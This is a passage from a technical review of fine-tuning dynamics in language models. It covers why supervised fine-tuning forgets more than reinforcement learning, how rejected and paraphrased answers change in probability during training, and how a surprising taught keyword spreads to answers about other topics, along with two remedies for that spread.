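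A classifier can therefore solve the task perfectly and end up at different distances from the base model. If the base model gives each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1, spreading the probability evenly over the five correct labels gives a divergence of 0.69, and putting it all on one correct label gives 2.30. The law uses the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which is infinite for a perfect classifier because some labels have zero probability. Real training stops short of zero. If each label that training has ruled out keeps a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 1.96 for the even spread and 3.92 for the single label.

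Shenfeld and colleagues then computed the closest perfectly accurate distribution for each image and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels retained more knowledge of clothing than reinforcement learning did, and had the best trade-off of any method they tried. When the labels came from a classifier already trained with reinforcement learning, SFT matched that classifier within noise. These two results are the best evidence for the account, because both experiments kept SFT's loss and changed only the labels. Other candidate predictors of forgetting also did less well in the toy experiment. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached an R² of at most 0.58, and changes in internal activity reached at most 0.55.

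Their theory and their law use different orders of the divergence. In their theorem, reinforcement learning under idealised conditions converges to the accurate model with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which puts the tuned model first. This order had an R² of 0.93 in the toy experiment, so the choice made little difference there. The two orders could give more different results in language models, which have far more possible responses.

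### Training on the model's own answers

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the constructed labels is the base model's own answers with the wrong ones removed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained on such data, a method they called Self-SFT. They compared it with GRPO and with SFT on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), multiple-choice general knowledge questions (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown).

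Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each cell shows the divergence between the base and tuned models on the new task, then the average drop in percentage points on other tasks.

| New task | Self-SFT | SFT on the larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
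| Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |

This differs from the toy result, probably because Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs. A few fixed answers represent the distribution they came from poorly, and a model that fits them closely assigns less probability to the many other answers it could have written. The table shows that the tuned models ended up far from the base model, even though the training data came from the base model itself.

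Results were better when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch and trained on the correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss, a method called Iterative-SFT. Its accuracy on the new task was about the same as that of SFT on the larger model's answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers that a model had produced during a GRPO run also caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT.

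The same table is the most direct test of the KL law by another group, and it supports the law only moderately. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variance. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. But the kind of SFT with the smaller divergence sometimes caused more forgetting. After training on MMLU, Self-SFT left the model closer to its starting point than the other kind did, but the model forgot more.

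Similar divergences can also accompany very different losses on different tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 and no loss, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and a loss of 26.2 points. Response length may be part of the reason, since the divergence between two distributions over whole responses adds up token by token. Chen and colleagues estimated each value from only 100 examples, and pooling tasks with such different scales would weaken the correlation even if the law held within each task. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a single curve for all tasks than against a separate curve for each task.

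### Why a loss that covers every mode still forgets

In experiments, reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model causes less forgetting than SFT, although the usual textbook description of KL divergence suggests it should cause more. Textbooks often call the forward KL, which SFT minimises, *mode-covering*. A mode is a peak of a distribution, or more loosely a kind of response. The forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something in the data, so minimising it should spread the model over every mode. The *reverse KL*, with the model first, is called *mode-seeking* because it can be low when the model matches one mode and gives the others little probability. Reinforcement learning with this penalty is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL.

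Fine-tuning can weaken a model's old abilities partly because minimizing the forward KL trains the model to cover the modes of the fine-tuning data. The old abilities are modes of the original model, and the loss does nothing to preserve them if the data contain no examples of them.

Chen and colleagues used bell curves to compare training under the forward KL and the reverse KL. Their target distribution has an old mode at −3.0, with three quarters of the probability, and a new mode at 3.5, with the remaining quarter. When the model was a single bell curve that started near the old mode, it lost less overlap with that mode under the forward KL, consistent with the textbook reasoning. By the time the curve had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new mode (on a scale from 0 to 1), it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under the forward KL and 0.70 under the reverse KL.

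Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old mode and a spare one at 0.5. Under the reverse KL, the spare curve moved to the new mode and the old curve stayed largely intact. Under the forward KL, the spare curve stretched towards the new data, and the old curve then lost probability, reducing its overlap by 0.12. They argue that language models resemble this two-curve model because they already contain many modes.

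Different learning rates complicate the comparison between the forward and reverse KL. The forward-KL run that forgot used a learning rate of 0.15, and the reverse-KL run used 0.01. At 0.01, the forward KL failed to learn the new mode, though every run ended after at most 1,000 steps. In these experiments, the reverse KL also started to forget when the new mode was further away, so distance matters for both objectives.

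Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-mode picture into theorems. In the simplest case, the model already has perfect copies of the old distribution $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new one $p_{\text{new}}$, and can only adjust the weight $w$ on the old one. SFT on new data alone then minimises

$$L(w) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, w\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}\big)$$

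For any two distinct distributions, the loss $L$ provably rises strictly with $w$, the weight on the old distribution. Its only minimum is therefore at $w = 0$, where the model no longer includes the old distribution. If the two distributions don't overlap, the loss is $-\log(1-w)$, which is 1.39 at $w = 0.75$ and falls to zero as $w$ does.

The theorem describes the end of training, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reach. Suppose the weight $w$ comes from a logit, as in a softmax, and the distributions don't overlap. The slope of the loss with respect to that logit is then $w$, so gradient descent lowers the weight more slowly as it shrinks. Starting from 0.75, continuous gradient descent takes about 12 units of time to reach 0.1 and about 104 to reach 0.01.

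Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that the reverse KL keeps the old mode at its proper weight, but they use a target that includes the old mode for the reverse KL and one that excludes it for the forward KL. If the target were the new data alone, the reverse KL would also be smallest at $w = 0$, where the model matches the target exactly. They also show that the forward KL keeps the old mode when the target is mixed: if a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old distribution, the best weight is exactly $\lambda$. In this setting, the target determines what the fully trained model retains, and the direction of the KL only affects how training gets there.

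They justify the mixed target by pointing out that reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. But Shenfeld and colleagues saw little forgetting without the penalty, and Chen and colleagues got similar trade-offs from GRPO with and without it, except with Llama models on IFEval. So the penalty can't be the main reason reinforcement learning forgot less in these experiments.

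The two-mode model also has no prompts. A model should put all its weight on chemistry answers when it is asked chemistry questions. This becomes forgetting only if the same weight also determines its answers to coding questions, as in the mixture of speakers or tasks. The theorem assumes this link between prompts without explaining it.

### On-policy data, mode-seeking or negative examples

Researchers disagree about which feature of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data, which they say makes the method mode-seeking. According to Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues (2025) credit the *advantage*, which is an answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues instead describe Lai and colleagues' explanation as learning from negative examples. These two descriptions of Lai and colleagues' explanation overlap,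 because a wrong answer gets a below-average reward and therefore a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability.

To separate negative examples from on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

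SimPO is a preference-tuning method, and here its wrong answers came from another model. The two methods in the top row had similar trade-offs, with less forgetting and smaller divergences than the two in the bottom row. Using wrong answers made little difference. The comparison is well designed, but it covers one task and one model.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses no advantage. REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, and a method might forget less simply because it learns less. One comparison avoids this problem because REINFORCE learned more than SFT. On Countdown, Qwen 2.5 7B gained 11.9 points under REINFORCE and 10.4 under SFT. Its scores on other tasks rose by 0.1 points under REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 under SFT.

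The effects of on-policy data and mode-seeking are harder to separate. Iterative-SFT doesn't separate them because, although it uses the SFT loss, repeatedly training a model on its own correct answers is close to the simplest form of reinforcement learning. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a later method from Shenfeld and others, is more informative. The model generates an answer and is trained to match, token by token, the predictions of a slowly updated copy of itself that is also given a worked answer. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) writes this as a KL divergence with the copy first and the model second, which is the mode-covering order at each token. If SDFT causes less forgetting than SFT, the order of the divergence is probably not the reason. But the copy's predictions are also closer to the model's own than answers from another source are,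 so SDFT changes the distance between the training data and the model as well as the sampling.

### Smaller steps

All these comparisons depend on the SFT settings the researchers chose. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on judging how well products match a shopper's query. They found that a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ preserved most general ability and improved performance on the new task almost as much as higher rates did. Many of the studies that reported severe losses had used 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵. Shenfeld and colleagues used rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. They used a similar range for reinforcement learning, but those models forgot little.

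Joshi and colleagues revisited experiments in which others had reported large losses. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on old ones than with the original settings. They also retested Chen and colleagues' worst case, a reported drop of 38.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. With different training settings, SFT matched GRPO on MMLU and showed essentially no loss elsewhere.

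Joshi and colleagues then tuned SFT and SDFT to maximize the sum of new-task gain and retention. On chemistry, SFT gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on old tasks, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. SDFT kept a clear advantage on questions from the American bar exam. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points on old tasks, SFT gained 7.3 points on these questions and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT was also less sensitive to the learning rate.

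So off-policy data doesn't have to cause severe forgetting, but on some tasks it makes forgetting harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues found that Self-SFT with a tenfold lower learning rate forgot less but never reached the same accuracy, even after ten epochs. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports that lowering the learning rate reduces accuracy on the new task. Batch size may account for some of the disagreement, because smaller batches give a model more steps per epoch, and Joshi and colleagues changed batch size and learning rate together. Large losses remain common. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities.

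Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the effect of small steps. For a required improvement $\Delta$ on the new task and an effective step size $\lambda$, they bound the loss on old data by

$$k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so the bound allows some forgetting however small the steps are. This fits their finding that a low rate didn't remove the whole loss in every case.

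This theory represents distance by $s$, the expected number of low-probability tokens in a training example. The largest step that keeps forgetting within a given limit is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, so four times as many such tokens halves the safe step. A result from the shopping task is consistent with this: training on labels alone tolerated a learning rate five times higher than training with written reasoning. But the labels alone were also much shorter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of unlikely tokens.

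*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* bounds the forgetting from each step by the learning rate times the square root of the loss on the current batch. The loss is usually highest early in training, when the model is furthest from the data. The paper's method compensates by lowering the learning rate when the loss is high, so a batch with a loss of 4 would get half the learning rate of a batch with a loss of 1.

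Changing the model before fine-tuning can also shorten the distance. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) added a small share of specialist text to pretraining, which barely changed the models' loss on general text. These models started fine-tuning with a lower loss on the specialist data and forgot less. They also needed less aggressive training to learn that data, so they may have forgotten less because of the shorter starting distance, the gentler training or both.

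### Cause or correlate

Distance on the new task can't cause forgetting by itself. A program could send chemistry questions to a fine-tuned copy of a model and all other questions to the original. However far the copy diverged from the original on chemistry questions, the program's answers to other questions would stay the same. In an ordinary model, the same weights produce the answers to both kinds of question, and a full explanation of forgetting has to include that link. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic account of this link.

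The divergence on the new task and the disturbance elsewhere might vary together without one causing the other. The step size and the residual scale a training step's effect at every prompt, so increasing either one increases both the divergence and the disturbance. On this view, how well the divergence predicts the disturbance depends on the update kernel between old and new tasks staying much the same from run to run. That would also explain why a single curve fits well within one task and badly across several.

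Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with constructed labels doesn't rule this out, because the labels changed both the residuals and the divergence. A better experiment would compare SFT and reinforcement learning models with the same new-task accuracy and the same divergence from the base model. If the SFT models still forgot more, something other than divergence would have to explain the difference.

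Mixing old-task examples into the SFT data would also test the law. According to Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's result, this should protect old abilities. If it did so while the divergence on new-task prompts stayed the same, that divergence would not determine forgetting, even if it predicts forgetting well in runs without old-task examples.

The easiest test would use models like those that Joshi and colleagues have already trained. They found no warning signs of severe forgetting in the new-task loss or in how far the weights had moved, but they did not check divergence from the base model. If the runs with low learning rates had much smaller divergences at similar accuracy, the KL law would explain their result, and on-policy data would be one of several ways to stay close to the base model. If the divergences were about the same, the law would fail in the settings that inspired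 it.

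## Do untrained answers to a trained prompt gain or lose probability?

Competition should mostly lower the probability of an untrained answer to a trained prompt, at the first token where the answer differs from the target. Shared parameters should raise the probability of answers similar to the target. Together, these effects could make an answer's probability rise and then fall, if the upward effect fades sooner than the downward one. The inference account also predicts that many rejected answers will gain probability, because they sound like they came from the same assistant as the chosen ones.

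For one class of answers, the direction is certain whichever account is right. Sample answers from the base model $\pi_0$ before training, then score them again under the tuned model $\pi$. The average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is never positive. In the earlier example of an even split that became 0.99 and 0.01, one answer gained 0.68 in log-probability and the other lost 3.91, an average change of −1.61. The base model's own answers therefore lose log-probability on average as soon as fine-tuning changes anything. The formula doesn't cover answers from other sources, such as paraphrases of the target or the rejected answers in preference data, so their direction has to come from experiments.

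### Rejected answers that rose

In an early study, *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preference pairs. During training they also measured the log-probabilities of the rejected answers in each batch. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers were sometimes more probable.

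The residual pushes every non-target logit down, so Hong and colleagues are wrong to explain the rise in rejected answers' probabilities by saying that the SFT loss doesn't directly penalize those logits. A missing penalty couldn't cause the rise either, because a loss that had no effect on rejected answers would leave their probabilities unchanged. Hong and colleagues also mention a likely cause, which is that training moves the model towards the domain of dialogue. That shift is an effect of shared parameters or of inference about the speaker.

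Even a small effect of this kind can outweigh the competition, because when a rejected answer differs from the target at the first token, competition acts directly on only that token. Suppose the answer has 20 tokens. Training halves the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.69, and raises the probability of each of the other 19 by 5%, which adds 0.93. The answer's log-probability rises by 0.23 overall. If further training cuts the first token's probability to 0.02 and leaves the others 10% above their starting values, the total loss is 2.30 and the total gain is 1.81, so the answer is less probable than it was before training.

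The pilot may not have involved even that one token. The other SFT runs in *ORPO* lasted one epoch. If this one did too, and if the researchers took the log-probabilities from the forward pass before each update, as is usual, then they scored each rejected answer just before the model first trained on its prompt. The curve would then show how training on *other* prompts affects a rejected answer, before the target at its own prompt has competed with it. One would expect a rise in that case.

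There is a hint that the same thing happens in a larger model. The method that Hong and colleagues propose, also called ORPO, adds a second term to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y^+ \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y^- \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours the chosen answer $y^+$ over the rejected one $y^-$. Mistral 7B was trained on the UltraFeedback data with three values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where the loss is mostly ordinary SFT, the probability of the chosen answers rose and that of the rejected answers did not fall. At 0.5, the probability of the chosen answers rose and that of the rejected answers fell. At 1.0, both fell. The result at 0.1 suggests that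 the SFT term kept the probability of the rejected answers from falling when the penalty on them was weak.

### A rise, then a fall

Ren and Sutherland followed untrained answers for longer and in more detail. They drew 5,000 training examples at random from each of HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They ran SFT on only the prompts and chosen answers, in batches of four, for several epochs. Every 25 updates, or 50 times per epoch, they computed the average log-probability of each kind of answer across the same 500 training prompts.

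| Answer, scored after a training prompt | Log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|
| Target | Rises throughout |
| ChatGPT's rewordings of the target | Rises slightly, then gradually falls |
| Rejected answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then gradually falls |
| Chosen answer to a question from the test set | Rises slightly, then gradually falls |
| Unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then gradually falls |
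| The target's words in random order | Falls throughout |
| Random English words | Falls throughout |

The targets of other training prompts behaved differently and kept rising, because the model also trains on those texts.

The pattern held for both datasets and all five models (four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5-0.5B). The Pythia models share their pretraining data and procedure, so their agreement shows mainly that size made little difference within that range. Qwen was pretrained differently, and its curves differed slightly, for instance on the unrelated sentences, but had the same general shape.

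Ren and Sutherland attribute the turning point, after which similar answers lose probability, to the shrinking residual, which is the gap between the model's prediction and the target. As the model learns the target, the upward pull on similar answers weakens until the downward push on everything except the target outweighs it.

This argument is incomplete because a shrinking residual can flatten a log-probability curve but can't reverse it. The pull and the push both come from the same residual. If the residual shrinks to a tenth of its size while its direction and the other two factors stay the same, the change in every answer's log-probability also shrinks to a tenth and keeps its sign. For a curve to reverse, the residual's direction, the kernel or the predictions at the observed answer must also change.

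One possibility is that the model learns what the targets have in common sooner than it learns the wording of each. Every example teaches the tone and format of an assistant's reply, which also suits a rejected answer. Only one example per epoch teaches a particular target's wording, and this favours that wording over others. Suppose the log-probability of an untrained answer changes at the rate

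$$a\,e^{-t} - b\,e^{-t/5}$$

where $t$ is the number of epochs, $a$ is the initial strength of the common part and $b$ that of the specific part. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, the answer gains for 1.5 epochs, peaks 0.39 above its starting value and eventually settles 0.5 below it. If both parts faded at the same rate, the curve would never turn. The numbers are invented, and nobody has yet separated the two parts in these experiments, but random words fit the idea: they have nothing in common with an assistant's reply, so $a$ is close to zero and they fall from the start.

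The order of the turning points is some evidence that the upward effect grows with similarity, whatever makes that effect fade. The probability of unrelated sentences began to fall earlier than that of chosen answers to test questions. Ren and Sutherland point out that most of the unrelated sentences are descriptions, whereas the test answers, like the targets, reply to a question and so should have a larger kernel with the targets. The formula above gives the same order, since doubling $a$ moves the turning point from 1.5 epochs to 2.4.

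### Paraphrases and held-out prompts

A more direct test of similarity is to change only the answers the model is trained on. After the usual training on chosen answers, rewordings of the chosen answers lost probability more slowly than the base model's own answers, while rewordings of the rejected answers lost it about as fast. Ren and Sutherland then trained the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rejected answers instead. Rewordings of the rejected answers then fell slightly more slowly than the base model's own answers, and rewordings of the chosen answers fell about as fast.

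The base model's own answers are a poor neutral baseline because their probability has to fall on average. A paraphrase may fall more slowly than they do even if training on the target did nothing to support it. The reversal is better evidence, because the baseline was the same kind of answer both times and the advantage moved with the target. Training on an answer does support its paraphrases, but too weakly to keep their probability rising.

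Ren and Sutherland also suggest that the models' probabilities may depend more on an answer's form than on its meaning, since rewordings meant to keep the form were usually more probable than those meant to keep the meaning. But they had told ChatGPT to use as many different words as possible in the rewordings meant to keep the meaning, and unusual wording lowers probability even before training. The two sets may not differ much in meaning either. In the cigarette example, the rewording meant to change the target's meaning asks for details about the odour, which is close to what the target asks.

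They obtained a different ranking by building a second set of probes from test prompts. Neither these prompts nor their answers had appeared in training. They compared the curves at training prompts with those at test prompts, using one Qwen and one Pythia model on HH-RLHF. This comparison removes differences in how probable the texts were to begin with. Targets benefited most from having their prompt in the training data, followed by targets of other prompts, rewordings that kept the meaning and, last, rewordings that kept the form. However, they judged the differences by eye and call the ordering rough.

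Paraphrases did better at training prompts than at test prompts. If they fell mainly because they compete with the target at the same prompt, they should have done worse at training prompts, where that competition takes place. Their late fall therefore seems to come mostly from training on the other examples, and training on the prompt itself slows it. For the chosen answers to test prompts, this late fall is the usual sign of overfitting, because their average negative log-probability is the validation loss, which falls and then rises over repeated epochs.

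### Why the two studies differ

Differences in training length explain much of the apparent conflict between findings of a steady rise and findings of a rise followed by a fall. Hong and colleagues probably trained on each prompt once. Ren and Sutherland trained on the same 5,000 examples several times, and their curves also rise at first before falling. The number of epochs is only a rough measure of the amount of training, though, because the learning rates also differed. Hong and colleagues usually used a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, twenty times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Ren and Sutherland used in the SFT runs they continued with DPO.

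The difference might come from the measures, and the data can't explain much of it because both groups used HH-RLHF. Hong and colleagues divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, while Ren and Sutherland use the total. This choice doesn't affect the sign of the change for a single answer, but it can affect the sign for an average over answers. If a 10-token answer gains 0.2 per token and a 200-token answer loses 0.02 per token, the average total falls by 1, while the average per token rises by 0.09. Each point on the pilot's curve also comes from a new batch of prompts, whereas the 500 probed prompts stayed the same throughout.

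### Training on the rejected answers too

To weaken the squeezing effect in later preference training, Ren and Sutherland also tried including the rejected answers in SFT. Using 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, they trained one model on only the chosen answers and another on both answers as separate examples, for two epochs each. They then gave both models the same DPO training and had two other language models compare their replies to 1,000 test questions. The table shows how often the judges preferred the model trained on both answers.

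| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points. Before DPO, training on worse answers slightly harmed the model, as one would expect. After four epochs of DPO, both judges clearly preferred the model trained on both answers. After two epochs, Claude's preference was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison left out degenerate replies, such as those that repeated phrases. The model trained on both answers produced fewer of these, so the figures may understate its advantage.

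The extra SFT examples, which doubled the number of updates per epoch, could account for some of the benefit. A control model trained on the chosen answers plus 5,000 paraphrases of them would show whether the benefit comes specifically from the rejected answers.

During SFT, the chosen answers' log-probabilities followed almost the same curve whether or not the model also trained on the rejected answers. If whole answers competed strongly for probability, raising the probability of the rejected answers should have kept the probability of the chosen ones lower. The extra updates may have masked some of this effect, but the result is consistent with two long answers competing mostly at the token where they first differ.

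*ORPO* does the opposite and lowers the probability of rejected answers during SFT. With OPT-350M on HH-RLHF, the probability of rejected answers fell, while that of chosen answers rose about as much as in the pilot. A reward model scored ORPO's responses higher than those of plain SFT 82.7% of the time, but higher than those of SFT followed by DPO only 49.4% of the time. So the success of one method doesn't show that the other is a mistake. A developer who raises the probability of rejected answers during SFT relies on DPO to lower it afterward.

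### Larger models and missing measurements

In his thesis, Ren describes the experimental evidence as limited to medium-sized datasets and models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, took some of the same ideas to a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which handles images as well as text. They too bring rejected answers into the SFT stage, with the loss

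$$-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) + \lambda \max\!\big(0,\; C + \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over each batch. They describe the second term as making sure that rejected answers keep enough probability. As written, it does the reverse. With $C = 50$, a rejected answer with a log-probability of −45 adds a penalty of $5\lambda$, and one at −55 adds nothing, so the term puts a ceiling on the rejected answers' probability.

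After this stage, Zhang and colleagues apply a version of DPO that pushes down less on rejected answers that are already improbable. On a standard image-captioning test, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, against 136.9 for plain DPO and 136.5 for SFT. They credit the gain mainly to the weaker push in the DPO stage. The scores are therefore consistent with the squeezing effect in a large model, but we can't tell from them whether plain SFT makes the rejected answers more or less probable.

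One could test whether competition or overfitting causes the fall by scoring a large model's rejected answers at both training and held-out prompts, then dividing each change in probability among the opening shared with the target, the first differing token and the remaining tokens. If competition causes the fall, most of it should occur at the first differing token, and only after the model has trained on that prompt. If overfitting causes it, the fall should spread over the later tokens and appear at held-out prompts too.

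Researchers could test the cause of the early rise by starting from a model that already answers like an assistant. Such a model has little left to learn about the format of dialogue, so if learning that format causes the rise, its rejected answers should gain less probability than those of a plain pretrained model given the same data. Training only on new examples would show whether the later fall needs repetition. In all these runs, researchers could also compare the gradient-based forecast described earlier with the actual change after each update.

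## Why do taught facts and phrases appear in answers to other questions?

Ren and Sutherland found that the target response for one training prompt keeps gaining probability as an answer to another prompt, although more slowly than that prompt's own target. They propose that this could explain some *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The model may answer one question with a phrase or fact from the training answer to another. They call this explanation hypothetical, and their evidence is a curve of average log-probabilities rather than a count of borrowed answers.

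The curve could rise even if models borrowed less, because gains on an answer's later tokens can outweigh a loss on its first token. If the first token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the model starts the answer a tenth as often, no matter how likely the later tokens have become.

### One word in the wrong places

Measuring a single word avoids this problem. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts for *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). Each text contained one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from true statements through exaggerations and falsehoods to words in random order.

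They taught a model one text per run, so every full condition required 1,320 runs. The model trained on batches of eight ordinary examples, and they replaced one example with the chosen text in each of 20 consecutive batches during instruction tuning, or 40 during continued pretraining on Wikipedia.

They then computed two scores for the keyword $k$. Let $c$ be the text that leads up to it, and let $t_1, \dots, t_n$ be test openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The memorisation and priming scores are

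$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid c)}, \qquad S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid t_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid t_j)}$$

A score of 1 means no change on average. Because the priming score averages ratios, a large ratio after one opening can dominate it. If the keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand after one opening, and from 1% to 2% after another, the score is 501 although the model still rarely writes the word. But when Sun and colleagues sampled text after the test openings, the keyword did appear more often.

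One of the texts claims that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a PaLM 2 model also used vermilion for sand, human skin and polluted water. It completed the prompt about water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases the new word replaced an answer that had been very likely, such as grey for sand. Training also affected answers on other themes, such as when a text about a colour changed answers about jobs or countries, but this effect was much weaker, though still measurable.

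Sun and colleagues compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its own text. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 10⁻³, with very little above that threshold. The threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The relationship emerged after just three showings of the text, even when the model saw it only once every 20 batches.

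The relationship holds even among texts with the same keyword. All 110 texts for a keyword share the same test openings and starting model, so their priming scores have the same denominator. The relationship therefore isn't an artefact of dividing by small numbers.

### Why a surprising word spreads further

The push on a target word's logit is proportional to its residual, $1 - p$, which is 0.999 for a word with a probability of 10⁻³ and 0.99999 for one at 10⁻⁵. The first training step therefore pushes the two words almost equally hard, so the less likely word's larger residual explains little. The push on the less likely word lasts longer because its logit has further to rise.

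The table shows how raising a response's probability to 0.9 in one context affects its probability in another. It assumes that 30% of the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, carries over through the update kernel.

| Starting probability | Climb in log-odds | Climb elsewhere | Odds elsewhere multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10⁻³ | 9.1 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 13.7 | 4.1 | 61 |

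Accumulated pushes can explain why surprising words spread further, but they would produce a gradual increase with no threshold at 10⁻³. They would also make priming and memorisation grow together. Sun and colleagues found that, over the first five training steps, the two scores rose together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The correlation also differed significantly in an instruction-tuned model with PaLM 2's architecture. The researchers write that they still do not understand the mechanism.

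Another possible reason is that the model lacks features connecting a surprising word to its context. A model trained on text about bananas presumably has features that connect them with yellow, so learning a text about yellow bananas requires little change. With a text about vermilion bananas, the early training steps may have to rely on more general features, including one that signals that a colour comes next. Questions about sand and water would also activate that feature, while questions about jobs would not. This fits the weaker spread to other themes, but nobody has found such a feature in these models.

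Sun and colleagues also put each text in the prompt instead of training on it. The keyword's prior probability was then much more weakly related to priming. If fine-tuning worked like conditioning on the text, as the inference account holds, the two procedures should have given similar results. The comparison is confounded, though, because the researchers also told the model in the prompt that the strange story was true and invited it to list consequences.

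### Two remedies

To test whether surprise causes priming, Sun and colleagues rewrote texts to make the keyword less surprising. Their "stepping-stone" method introduces a closely related idea before the keyword. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a claim that they are a bright red-orange, more accurately described as vermilion. Some of the surprise then comes at "red-orange", which makes "vermilion" much easier to predict.

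They applied this to the four texts for each keyword that had caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original text. Because these texts were chosen for their extreme scores, any rewriting might have lowered the scores, but plain rewording and adding consequences of the claim both reduced priming less than this method did. This makes it more likely that surprise helps cause priming. However, the score measures only the keyword, so the method may have shifted some of the priming to "red-orange", which the score doesn't measure.

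The other remedy edits the weights instead of the text. After the 20 training steps, "ignore-top-k" restores the 8% of weights that changed most to their earlier values and keeps the other changes. Memorisation of the new text remained largely intact, while the median priming score fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma-2b and about 50% in Llama-7b. PaLM 2's ability to predict Wikipedia text didn't decline.

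The paper's claim that the remedies reduce priming by 50 to 95% combines these results. The percentages apply to the score, so a keyword that had become 100 times more likely would still be about four times more likely after a 96% cut. Sun and colleagues found ignore-top-k by accident, while testing which slices of the update mattered, and have no explanation for it. It may work because the largest changes are the ones that many contexts share. Palit and colleagues' work on forgetting is consistent with this, since removing the largest direction of each weight update mostly undid the collapse of old facts.

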